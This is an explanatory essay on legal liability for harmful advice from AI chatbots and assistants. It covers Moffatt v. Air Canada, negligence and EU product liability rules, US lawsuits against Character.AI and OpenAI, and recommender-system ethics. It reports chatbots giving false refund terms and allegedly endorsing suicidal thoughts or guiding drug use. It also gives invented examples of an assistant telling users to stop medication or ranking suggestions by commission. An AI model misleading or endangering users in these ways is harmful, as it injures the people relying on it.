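### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. But its reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket at full price, then another for the return journey, and applied for the reduction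 within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

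Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Having the correct information elsewhere on its site did not excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another or to check one against the other. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not produce them. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

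The decision carries little weight as a precedent. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. The mistake was also easy to identify, because it was a false statement about the airline's own refund policy. A court would find it harder to decide whether advice to buy shares was careless, because advice can turn out badly without being wrong.

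The decision records that Moffatt asked about bereavement fares, but it does not record a question about claiming after the flight. The chatbot may have added that possibility to its answer unasked. Rivers did not investigate this, because under his reasoning the airline's duty came from its relationship with a customer and did not depend on what the customer had typed.

### Selling an "intelligent assistant"

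Wong, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, says Moffatt appears to be the only authority directly on whether a provider owes a duty of care for its chatbot's misstatements. He thinks the 2021 cases suggest that it does. The difficult issue is the duty's scope, meaning the kinds of loss it covers, and Wong expects this to depend heavily on how the provider has described the product. If a company markets a chatbot as an intelligent assistant, a court could find that its purpose is to provide a service comparable to a human secretary's. The company would then be responsible for information and advice at that level.

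The comparison with a secretary may help users less than it first appears, because although a good secretary would notice that an internet bill had gone up, few employers would expect one to recommend a share fund or comment on their medication. The companies' larger promises matter more, since a company whose chief executive promises better health and finances, as Meta's has, will struggle to argue that its duty excludes losses involving savings or medicine.

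Wong expects courts to decide whether a provider owes a duty by looking at the purpose of all the relevant statements together. If only the contract and the provider's fixed warnings counted, the provider could remove its duty through its own wording. He says it would be odd if a person who gave detailed legal or medical advice for a fee could do that with a general disclaimer. He also rejects counting everything a chatbot wrote, because users could then manipulate it into posing as their doctor and sue.

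Older cases support his doubts about disclaimers. Heller's disclaimer worked, but it was part of a reference from one bank to another on behalf of a business. Teaching notes from Sapienza University of Rome describe *Smith v Eric S Bush*, in which surveyors working for a mortgage lender reported that a house needed no significant repairs. The buyer relied on the report, and the chimney stack later fell down. The surveyors' disclaimer of liability failed the reasonableness test in the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. Someone who pays a monthly subscription for an assistant is more like the house buyer than the advertising agency.

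A specific warning should work better than a general one. If a message recommending a share fund says that the assistant has not checked whether the user will need the money soon, the user knows which risk they still have to consider, which they would not learn from "AI can make mistakes". But a company that sends such a message unasked would also have to explain why it recommended moving someone's savings before checking something so basic.

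### The purpose test in the savings pair

In the savings pair, it is careless to recommend shares for money that the user may need at short notice. A fall in share prices does not show that anyone was careless. An adviser should take care over the purpose of a reserve because the owner might have to sell when prices are low. When the boiler breaks and the user sells at a $3,000 loss, that risk has occurred, so the loss is within the scope of the duty, assuming that the company owes one.

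The assistant's message also advises the user on a course of action. In *Manchester Building Society*, Lord Leggatt wrote that an adviser who is responsible for recommending a course of action is responsible for all its foreseeable risks. He thought such responsibility would be rare in business, where clients usually make the overall decision themselves, but that the position might be different for a private individual who relies on a financial adviser to recommend an investment. The savings pair resembles the private individual's case.

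All this applies equally when the user asks for a recommendation, as in "Should I do something better with my savings?" or "Should I put my reserve into this fund?" A reply to either question guides the user's decision, and a careless one exposes the user to the same $3,000 loss. The regulators' tests for a recommendation also treat requested and unrequested recommendations alike.

The result would differ if the user asked only what the fund charges. Suppose the assistant answers 0.2% a year when the true figure is 1.2%, and the user, who would not have invested at the higher rate, puts in $10,000. Within a year the shares fall by 30%. The company should have to pay roughly $100 for the extra charges but not the $3,000 loss, because the shares would have fallen as far if the charge had been 0.2%. The user remains responsible for deciding to invest, as Nykredit was for deciding to lend.

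The medicine pair has similar limits. If the user stops the drug on the assistant's advice and the illness returns, that is the harm a careful adviser would have guarded against. If the user instead feels less dizzy, climbs a ladder and falls because a rung is rotten, the company, like the mountaineer's doctor, is not responsible for the fall. Again, both results are the same whether the user or the assistant raised the subject.

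### What speaking first could change

The fact that an assistant gave advice unasked could still affect a claim in several ways, none of which the courts have settled for AI assistants. The usual summary of *Hedley Byrne* describes a person who *seeks* information, so a literal reading would give less protection to a user who never asked than to one who did. A company could argue that it assumed no responsibility for a stray remark, much as a guest at a party assumes none for a tip about shares.

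This argument seems weak for a product that people subscribe to. A request matters partly because the adviser learns from it that someone is about to rely on the reply. A company that sends savings notifications doesn't need to be told this, since it sends them hoping that users will act on them. Moffatt also gives some support for basing the duty on the commercial relationship. The argument is stronger when a free assistant sends a vague message on a subject its maker has never promised to cover.

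Giving advice unasked may also widen the duty's scope. When someone asks for advice, a court can use the question to identify the advice's purpose, which limits the duty. The haemophilia patient asked about one gene, and the building society asked about one accounting method. When nobody asked, a court has to infer the purpose from the message and the company's promises. An assistant can answer a user's question about a fund's charges with the bare figure. But if it sends that figure unprompted to someone with $10,000 in a savings account, the only apparent purpose is to encourage them to invest. The unprompted message is therefore closer to advice on a course of action, and the company could be liable for much more than $100 if the figure is wrong.

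A court could find it reasonable or unreasonable to rely on an unrequested suggestion. The company can argue that nobody should move their only reserve because of a notification, and that someone who asked for advice had better reason to trust the reply. The user can respond that a message based on their own accounts appears to come from an adviser who has already studied them. A company that advertises this kind of attention would have difficulty arguing that users were unreasonable to believe in it.

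Causation might seem much easier to prove when the assistant recommended something unasked. A civil claimant has to show that the recommendation more likely than not caused the action. In the invented figures for the savings pair, the recommendation accounted for 90% of the moves into shares by users who had not asked, but only about 31% of those by users who had, which is too low to meet that standard.

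But for a user who asked, the right comparison is with a careful reply, not silence. In Nykredit's case, Lord Nicholls compared the claimant's actual position with the position it would have been in if the defendant had fulfilled its duty. A careful reply would have warned the user to keep the reserve where it was. In those figures, the careless reply accounts for 48 of the 58 moves by users who asked, or about 83%, when compared with the warning. A judge would want evidence about the individual claimant as well as averages, but on these figures both users would probably succeed, and the user who hadn't asked would have almost no advantage.

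The user's own carelessness can reduce the damages, as the building society's did. A court may deduct a share for the user's fault from the whole loss before it applies any limit on what the adviser must pay. Estates Gazette reports a case in which a lender lost £611,748 after a valuer overvalued a property by £500,000. The lender was 20% to blame, which reduced the damages to £489,398. This was below the £500,000 limit, so the valuer had to pay all of it. If a court found the user in the savings pair 20% to blame, perhaps for ignoring an old boiler, the company would pay $2,400 of the $3,000.

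It is not obvious that asking should change that percentage, since both users read the same words and knew equally well what the money was for. But a user who asks may leave out an important fact or word the question misleadingly, and a court could reasonably hold that against them. A user who did not ask could not have misled the assistant, though they may have been careless in accepting a suggestion about a subject they had not thought through.

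Courts may take a long time to answer these questions. Wong doubts that an individual harmed by a chatbot's misstatement would find it worthwhile to sue a company like OpenAI. Compensation for a $3,000 loss would cover little of a lawyer's bill, and the user would also have to prove that the company was careless, which is difficult without knowing how the assistant works.

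## Can a bad suggestion make an assistant a defective product?

An injured user who cannot prove that a company was careless may still be able to claim that its assistant was a defective product. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defective product causes, often without proof of carelessness. Someone who gets an electric shock from a kettle has to show that the kettle was defective and caused the injury, but not what went wrong at the factory. Manufacturers bear this liability because they can test their products better than buyers can, and can spread the cost of accidents across everyone who buys them. Both reasons apply to the company behind an AI assistant. But the harm an assistant causes comes mostly from what it tells people, and courts have usually been reluctant to treat words as products.

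### Three kinds of defect

Lawyers distinguish manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. A kettle has a manufacturing defect if it differs from the company's intended design, for example because a wire came loose on the production line. It has a design defect if every kettle of that model is dangerous because of where the designers put the wire. A company fails to warn if it does not mention a danger, such as steam escaping near the handle, that users could have avoided if they had known.

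American courts mostly judge designs by one of two tests, or a mixture of them. A design fails the first if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk without costing too much or making the product much less useful.

Suppose a company trains its assistant never to tell users to stop taking a prescribed drug, but the assistant still does so once in a million messages. A user could call this a manufacturing defect, because the message differed from what the company intended. But every user's messages come from the same model, and developers know that language models sometimes produce output they were trained to avoid. It seems more natural to ask whether the design should have included a check to block such messages.

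The user might also complain about a missing warning. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, the average share of AI responses that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. A proactive assistant might show its only warning when the user connects their health records, and few people would remember it when the assistant messages them about their medication, possibly months later.

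### When the harm is in the words

Suppose a field guide describes a poisonous mushroom as edible, and a reader eats one. The book has no physical defect, but the information in it hurt the reader. If publishers had to pay for every honest mistake of this kind, they might avoid useful subjects, and readers can usually compare one book with another. These are the main reasons for keeping ideas and information outside product liability.

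A pilot's chart that shows a mountain 1,000 feet too low is harder to classify. It is also information on paper, but a pilot flying through cloud uses it much like an altimeter and cannot check it against other sources, so there is a good case for treating it as a product. The message about dizziness in the medicine pair is more like the chart than the field guide, because the software produces it for one patient, from that patient's records, and the patient is meant to act on it.

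The leading European case concerns a newspaper. On 31 December 2016, Austria's *Kronen-Zeitung* published a herbal expert's advice to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours. The article should have said two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. She sued the publisher and lost twice before Austria's Supreme Court referred the case to the EU's highest court.

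In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The court looked for defects in the product's own characteristics, including its presentation and use. The bad advice was about horseradish, not the newspaper, which was only the medium for a service, and the EU's 1985 product liability directive did not cover services. The court added that the reader might still have a claim on other grounds, such as fault. In *Product Liability for Information products*, a commentary in the *European Review of Private Law*, Piotr Machnikowski agrees with the result but not with all of the court's arguments.

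The reader had not asked the newspaper about horseradish, but the court attached no importance to this in the summary of its reasoning. The difference between a newspaper and an assistant matters more, because a proactive assistant exists largely to make suggestions, while the *Kronen-Zeitung* would have been much the same newspaper without its herbal column. The assistant's software also chooses the recipient, selects the facts and writes the message. Its maker could still argue that the software only delivers a service, but the advice is much harder to separate from the product than it was in the newspaper's case.

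### Software under the new EU rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive. It defines software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It also covers products that a business supplies free of charge. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian blogger about to release an app, notes that lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product at all.

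But the directive's preamble also says that information is not a product, and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. It does not say whether an AI system's advice is information in this sense. A company would argue that a message about tablets is content, like a page of an e-book.

Other examples in the preamble weaken that argument. The continuous supply of traffic data to a satnav counts as a component of the satnav, so bad data can make the device defective, even though traffic data is plainly information. The preamble also says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. That rule would achieve little for AI assistants if everything they wrote were exempt. The directive therefore probably covers harmful recommendations by an assistant, but the EU court will have to decide how much of the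 Krone ruling still applies.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, whether it can keep learning, and the needs of its intended users. A company that advertises help with health raises expectations, and it can't lower them with a long list of warnings, because the preamble says that warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. Contract terms cannot exclude liability either, so a disclaimer like the one that protected the bank in *Hedley Byrne* would not help.

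Failing to warn can also make an assistant defective. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, a court must take into account its failure to do so. An app sold specifically to detect dangerous drug combinations would fit this description. A general assistant that also orders groceries probably would not, although a court could still consider its maker's promises that it would notice problems when deciding what the public could expect. This gives companies some reason not to switch off useful warnings just to avoid liability.

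### Proving what went wrong

The user still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the user presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in a form that people can understand. In the medicine pair, the user might ask for records showing which message the assistant read and why it sent the notification.

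If the company refuses to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the court has established a defect, it must also presume that the defect caused the damage if defects of that kind typically do.

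The most important presumption for AI applies when a user faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link, for example because the technology is very complex. The user then only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, without explaining how the model works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The company may also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Showing that the defect appeared after release is usually no defense if it came from software or updates the company still controlled. This matters for assistants because their makers can change the model every few weeks. A court may reduce the compensation if the user was also at fault, but not because someone else, such as the user's doctor, contributed to the harm.

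If the directive covers the advice, these rules give a fairly clear result for the medicine pair. A user whose illness returns after they stop the drug has suffered a personal injury, and the public can reasonably expect an assistant not to recommend stopping a prescribed drug without medical advice. The result is almost the same whether or not the user asked. It also holds if the company never meant its assistant for medical advice, because foreseeable use under the directive includes predictable behaviour, and people predictably ask about their tablets.

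### Which countries have passed the law

EU countries have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith lawyers Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) report that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by September. Twelve other countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

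Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the government had still not put a bill before parliament. Until a country passes its own law, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

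National laws will also differ. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland and Sweden proposed to drop the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, which would make it easier for users to benefit from the presumption. Finland also does not let manufacturers use the limits of scientific knowledge as a defence. A user harmed by an assistant's suggestion might therefore win a claim in Finland that would fail in Germany.

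The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December, a date the European Union corrected in May 2026 from the original 9 December. If OpenAI's worldwide release of Dots on 2 December included subscribers in the EU, the older rules may continue to govern the version they received.

Later updates could bring Dots under the new directive, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one. Where no other safety law sets the threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. An update that let an assistant start commenting on people's medicines might qualify. If Meta first offers Muse in the EU after 8 December, the new rules should apply to it from the start.

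### What American courts have decided

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. The best-known ruling on chatbots came from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Google and Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, so, as in Tarasoff, she had to decide only whether the alleged facts could support a claim.

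Conway allowed the product liability claims to continue. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her ruling that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about sexual conversations and the characters' remarks on suicide. These were expressions, but Conway reasoned that the boy could have had the harmful conversations only because of the app's alleged design defects.

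The companies also argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but Futurism reports that Conway thought they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She did dismiss a claim that the companies had intentionally caused emotional distress. The Petrie-Flom Center's article suggests that courts may soon judge AI advice as a product instead of as expression. This goes further than Conway, who kept ideas and expressions out of the product claims. She also didn't find that the app was defective, and a settlement in such a case wouldn't establish that either.

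The cases against OpenAI have produced more allegations than rulings. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued the company in San Francisco for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use* lists the chatbot's memory and human-like manner among the design features they blame.

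The Raines also describe an alternative design. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If they can prove this, it would be strong evidence under the test that compares designs, since OpenAI could hardly say such a block was impossible to build. The company said its top priority was making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse".

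In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that the Raines' case be coordinated with others against OpenAI in California (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Superior Court, 2026). The National Law Review reports that there are twelve cases, and that the plaintiffs accuse ChatGPT of reinforcing delusions, endorsing suicidal thoughts and telling people how to harm themselves. Coordination means managing similar cases together, and does not decide whether any of these accusations is true.

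Two more suits followed the deaths of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman, and her son, who killed her and then himself. Fortune (2025) describes her estate's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft as the first to connect a chatbot with a homicide. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt a case about the deaths while related proceedings continued in a state court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that he thought the two suits were different enough to proceed at the same time. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product.

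The lawsuit closest to the medicine pair concerns a teenager who died of an overdose. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose* reports his parents' claim that earlier versions of ChatGPT sometimes refused to answer questions about drug use, but GPT-4o gave him more direct guidance and used his history of drug use to shape later replies. They accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, among other things. These are again only allegations, but they show that lawyers can base a design claim on answers to a user's own questions.

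### Is an interruption part of the design?

Conway's distinction between an app and the ideas it expresses seems to favour users who receive bad suggestions they didn't ask for. The maker decides when the assistant may speak and which data it may use before the assistant writes anything about dizziness. These decisions concern how the product works, and they seem much more like the position of a wire in a kettle than an idea in a book.

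An assistant may have no written rule telling it to send a notification whenever it finds a drug and a symptom together. The model may read the user's messages and choose the subject itself, which makes that choice as much an output as the wording. A company could compare this to an editor's choice of what to print, which is a form of expression. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the company still decided how often the model would look for subjects, what it could read, and whether anything would check its choice before the notification was sent.

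A more serious difficulty is that the interruption itself did not make the user ill. A message from the same trigger advising the user to call a pharmacist would have helped. The user therefore has to show that something in the design allowed a harmful message through. To see how a court might compare designs, suppose that 100,000 users take a drug that can cause dizziness and have mentioned feeling dizzy, and that 1% of those who stop taking it without medical advice suffer serious harm.

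| What the assistant does | Users who stop the drug without medical advice | Users seriously harmed by stopping | Serious falls prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells users to stop the drug | 30,000 | 300 | 200 |
| Mentions the side effect and tells users to ask a pharmacist first | 2,000 | 20 | 150 |

Telling users to stop causes 100 more serious injuries than it prevents, so it is worse than sending nothing. Referring them to a pharmacist prevents 130 more than it causes and costs the company very little. A user harmed by the message to stop could therefore argue that a safer design was available. The court would be comparing the results of two ways of building the assistant, so it would not have to decide whether any particular sentence was a product.

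The same comparison applies if the 100,000 users asked about their tablets. The company could still have built the assistant to refer them to a pharmacist, and a check that blocks the words "stop taking it" would work as well on a reply as on a notification. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI already treat memory, a human-like manner and missing safeguards as design features of a product that answers questions. A bad answer, like a bad suggestion, may therefore result from a defective design.

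A user who never asked for advice can still also argue that the assistant should have stayed silent. A court can consider silence as an alternative design for a suggestion but not for a reply, because an assistant can keep quiet only when nobody has asked it anything. In the table, silence would have been safer than telling users to stop, so the user who never asked could win even if the company proved that it could not have improved the message. This argument matters most where courts follow Conway's distinction strictly and refuse to consider the wording of a message.

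### Losing only money

The savings pair probably falls outside the EU directive. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used professionally. A company would have to pay if its assistant wiped a user's family photographs and recovering them cost money. But the preamble says that pure economic loss, which judges also treat cautiously in negligence, should not by itself create liability.

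The user who sold shares at a $3,000 loss suffered this kind of loss. They owned every share they had bought until they sold, though the shares' value had fallen. If the loss made the user seriously depressed, the directive might cover the cost of treatment, provided that a defect in the assistant caused the illness. It would not cover the $3,000, because the illness did not cause that loss. American product liability law also usually excludes purely financial losses.

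Whether the user can claim under the directive depends on what the bad advice damaged, not on whether the user asked about savings. This can produce odd results. Suppose the assistant suggests, unasked, that a user save money by turning off the heating during a week away in January. The pipes freeze and burst, and repairing the floor costs $3,000. This is property damage, so the user could claim under the directive without proving that anyone was careless. A user who lost the same amount by following the advice about shares would have to rely on negligence, a contract or the rules on financial advice.

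## What do recommender systems show about choosing for people?

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a user, such as the next video, the posts at the top of a feed or the goods on a shop's home page. Companies were using these systems to choose things for people without being asked long before the AI assistants of 2026. Researchers have had years to study the effects of these choices on millions of people, and American courts have begun to decide who is liable when one causes harm.

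### Candidates, predictions and a ranking

Most recommender systems work in three steps. First, the software gathers candidates, sometimes cutting millions of items down to a few hundred. Some systems look for items similar to those the user liked before. Others use collaborative filtering, which finds users with similar histories and collects what they liked. Second, the software predicts how the user would respond to each candidate, such as how likely they are to watch a video to the end. Third, it ranks the candidates by a score and shows the user the top few.

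The score reflects whatever the company wants more of, which engineers call the objective. Social media companies often choose engagement, which includes clicks, replies and time spent. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

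Someone has to decide how much each response counts. Suppose a reply counts 20 times as much as a like. A post with a 3% chance of a reply and a 5% chance of a like scores 20 × 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.65. A post with a 1% chance of a reply and a 30% chance of a like scores 0.50. The first post ranks higher, although the user is six times as likely to like the second.

The same method could choose a notification for the user in the savings pair, who has $10,000 in a low-interest account. Suppose this user also owes $2,000 on a credit card at 20% interest. The figures below are invented. The second-to-last column multiplies the chance that the user accepts by what the company would earn, and the last column multiplies it by the user's first-year gain. The fund has a negative value for the user because they may have to sell at a loss.

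| Suggestion | Chance that the user accepts | Average commission for the company | Average gain for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a share fund | 12% | 12% of $50 = $6 | 12% of −$100 = −$12 |
| Move to an account with higher interest | 20% | 20% of $5 = $1 | 20% of $200 = $40 |
| Pay off the credit card | 15% | $0 | 15% of $400 = $60 |

A company that ranks suggestions by acceptance will suggest the new account, one that ranks by commission will suggest the fund, and one that ranks by the user's gain will suggest paying off the card. All three rankings use the same data and predictions, so the company can't settle which ranking to use by improving its predictions. Choosing a ranking means deciding whose interests count and how much, which is an ethical decision even when an engineer makes it while adjusting a formula.

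The user's gain is also the hardest of the three to measure. The company learns within seconds whether someone tapped a button, but it may take years to learn whether a fund suited them. A team that has to show progress every quarter will be tempted to measure taps instead.

### Who decides, who can see why, and whose interests count

Writers on the ethics of recommender systems have raised six main worries: inappropriate content, loss of privacy, threats to users' autonomy, opacity, unfair treatment of some groups, and damage to public debate. They have mostly taken the recipient's point of view and written less about conflicts between recipients and the other parties a system serves. Autonomy, opacity and these conflicts matter most for assistants.

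A recommender system can threaten autonomy by narrowing the options people see, or by exploiting their habits to keep them watching. But filtering can also help people decide for themselves, since nobody could read every post or compare every fund. Less obviously, the software may sort people into categories that mean nothing to them. A user can understand a bank's label of "adventurous investor" and object to it. But if an assistant recommends shares because the user resembles people who open messages about money late at night, the user has no way to recognise or correct that description.

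Giving users more settings is a popular remedy. It helps people who understand the settings and have time for them, but shifts responsibility onto those who don't. For example, a setting that blocks suggestions about share funds would protect only users who had already thought about such funds, and a proactive assistant is partly meant for people who haven't.

Opacity means that users cannot tell why the system chose an item. Explaining the choice sometimes has side effects. If a shop tells customers that it recommends a product because it is popular, more of them will buy it, which makes it even more popular. An explanation can also be true but leave out what matters. "You have $10,000 earning very little" explains why the assistant brought up savings, but not why it suggested the fund instead of paying off the card. To understand that choice, the user needs to know what would have changed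 it, but few companies would volunteer a sentence like "We would have suggested paying off your card if this fund paid us no commission."

Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, ask who has a stake in a recommendation and how a system takes their interests into account. They find that designers of systems serving several parties have borrowed their methods from neoclassical welfare economics, which broadly judges an outcome by how well it satisfies the preferences of those affected. They defend this approach against some objections and think it can help explain the social side of recommendations.

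Milano's talk *Evaluating recommender systems* raises two difficulties with judging these systems by their consequences. The people a recommendation affects may differ from those the system represents, and it may be hard to compare the interests of different groups from a neutral standpoint. Both difficulties arise in the savings pair. The $10,000 may also be the only reserve of the user's partner, who has no account with the assistant and no column in the table. The company's $6 and the user's $12 are both sums of money, but a dollar of commission should not necessarily count as much as a dollar from someone's emergency fund. In the medicine pair, the company would have to weigh a fall that a warning prevents against a night of needless worry for somebody else.

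### What Twitter users said they wanted

Engagement would be a reasonable objective if people engaged mainly with what they wanted to see. Milli and colleagues tested this by auditing Twitter, now called X, over two weeks in February 2023. They recruited 806 users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and hid the posts while doing so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts each person followed. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of the user's choice of accounts.

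Participants then went through all the posts in random order. For each one, they said what emotions the author expressed, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also judged how partisan the post was and whether it was hostile to the other side.

The posts selected by the ranking expressed more anger than the chronological posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers normally vary. The political posts it selected were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 each, and left users feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that Twitter would want them to come back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

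Overall, users rated the posts chosen by the ranking slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political posts it chose lower, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking than without it. Engagement and stated preference therefore differed, but only modestly and mainly on politics. A company that looked only at the average rating would have concluded that its users were mildly pleased. Makers of assistants who look only at average approval could likewise miss poor suggestions about savings or medicine if users approve of most suggestions about restaurants and refunds.

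As an alternative, the researchers took the 20 or so posts that each person had judged and picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but most of the improvement came from removing posts by the user's political opponents and posts that attacked the user's own side. It contained about as much hostility towards the opponents as Twitter's selection did.

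Asking people what they want is therefore not a complete solution. In the savings pair, a user who has just bought a promising fund may well say they want more suggestions like it, and may keep saying so until the boiler breaks. A company can learn from a survey whether the user welcomed a suggestion, but not whether the suggestion was right.

The study has limits. Its participants were younger and more likely to support the Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged posts one by one instead of scrolling past them. The alternative selection could draw on only about 20 posts, half of which Twitter's ranking had picked. The effects on users may also be brief, since experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found that changing the ranking did not significantly affect political hostility. These limits don't undermine the comparison between what the ranking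 chose and what users said they wanted, because users were judging posts they had just read.

### A video that nobody searched for

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has long protected online services from most claims over information that someone else provided, but not from claims over information they provide themselves. A recommended video is hard to classify under this rule because a user made it but the platform chose who would see it.

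In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a recommendation that the user hadn't requested. According to the complaint, TikTok recommended to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of the "Blackout Challenge," which encouraged people to choke themselves until they passed out. She tried it and died. The video appeared on her For You Page, a feed that TikTok fills without a search, using a person's age, past activity and other data. Her mother sued for negligence and strict product liability, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

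The appeals court revived the claims about the recommendation. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the US Supreme Court had recently treated a platform's selection and arrangement of posts as the platform's own expression, protected by the First Amendment. The judges reasoned that if choosing the videos is TikTok's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also TikTok's own speech under Section 230, which therefore does not protect TikTok from these claims. The ruling only let the case continue and did not decide whether TikTok was careless or its feed defective.

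The court explained in a footnote that it reached this result because TikTok had promoted the video without any specific input from Nylah. If she had found it through the search function, TikTok "may be viewed more like a repository" of other people's content than a promoter of it. The judges did not decide that question, but their remark comes closer than most American law to making liability depend on whether the user asked.

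If a platform is responsible for a video because it chose the video, a user's search should reduce that responsibility only to the extent that the search narrowed the choice. Someone who searches for the Blackout Challenge by name has chosen the subject, and the platform only retrieves videos about it. But a child who searches for "fun things to try" leaves nearly all of the selection to TikTok's software, just as a user who asks an assistant "What should I do with my money?" leaves it to the assistant.

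Other courts had disagreed. The Third Circuit acknowledged that its decision might depart from *Force v. Facebook* (2019), in which another federal appeals court held that using algorithms to arrange and display other people's content to users does not make a platform the creator of that content, "even if the content is not actively sought by those users". In *Dyroff*, also from 2019, yet another appeals court held that recommendations and notifications are not content in themselves, a view under which it makes no difference whether anyone asked for the video.

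Paul Matey, one of the judges in Anderson, would have applied a different test. He thought Section 230 protects a platform that merely hosts a dangerous video, but not one that knowingly distributes it and recommends it to particular people. His test depends on what the company knew. The complaint alleged that TikTok knew children had died after watching such videos on their For You Pages. If so, TikTok would have known this even if a user had searched for the video.

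Critics on both sides of the result dislike the majority's argument. McBrien (2024), writing for the privacy group EPIC in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, welcomes the outcome but not the court's reasoning. The EFF, a digital rights group, thinks the court was wrong to conclude that TikTok loses Section 230 protection because the First Amendment protects its editorial choices. It also warns that without Section 230, platforms could be liable for every post and would be less willing to let people speak. That concern is serious for a company that hosts millions of strangers' videos, but it carries less weight when the company's own software wrote the words.

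### Verdicts about design

In 2026 juries began to decide cases about how social media companies design their services. MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that on 24 March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe Instagram and Facebook were and put young users at risk of sexual exploitation and damage to their mental health. A judge later required Meta to protect its youngest users and pay another $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*.

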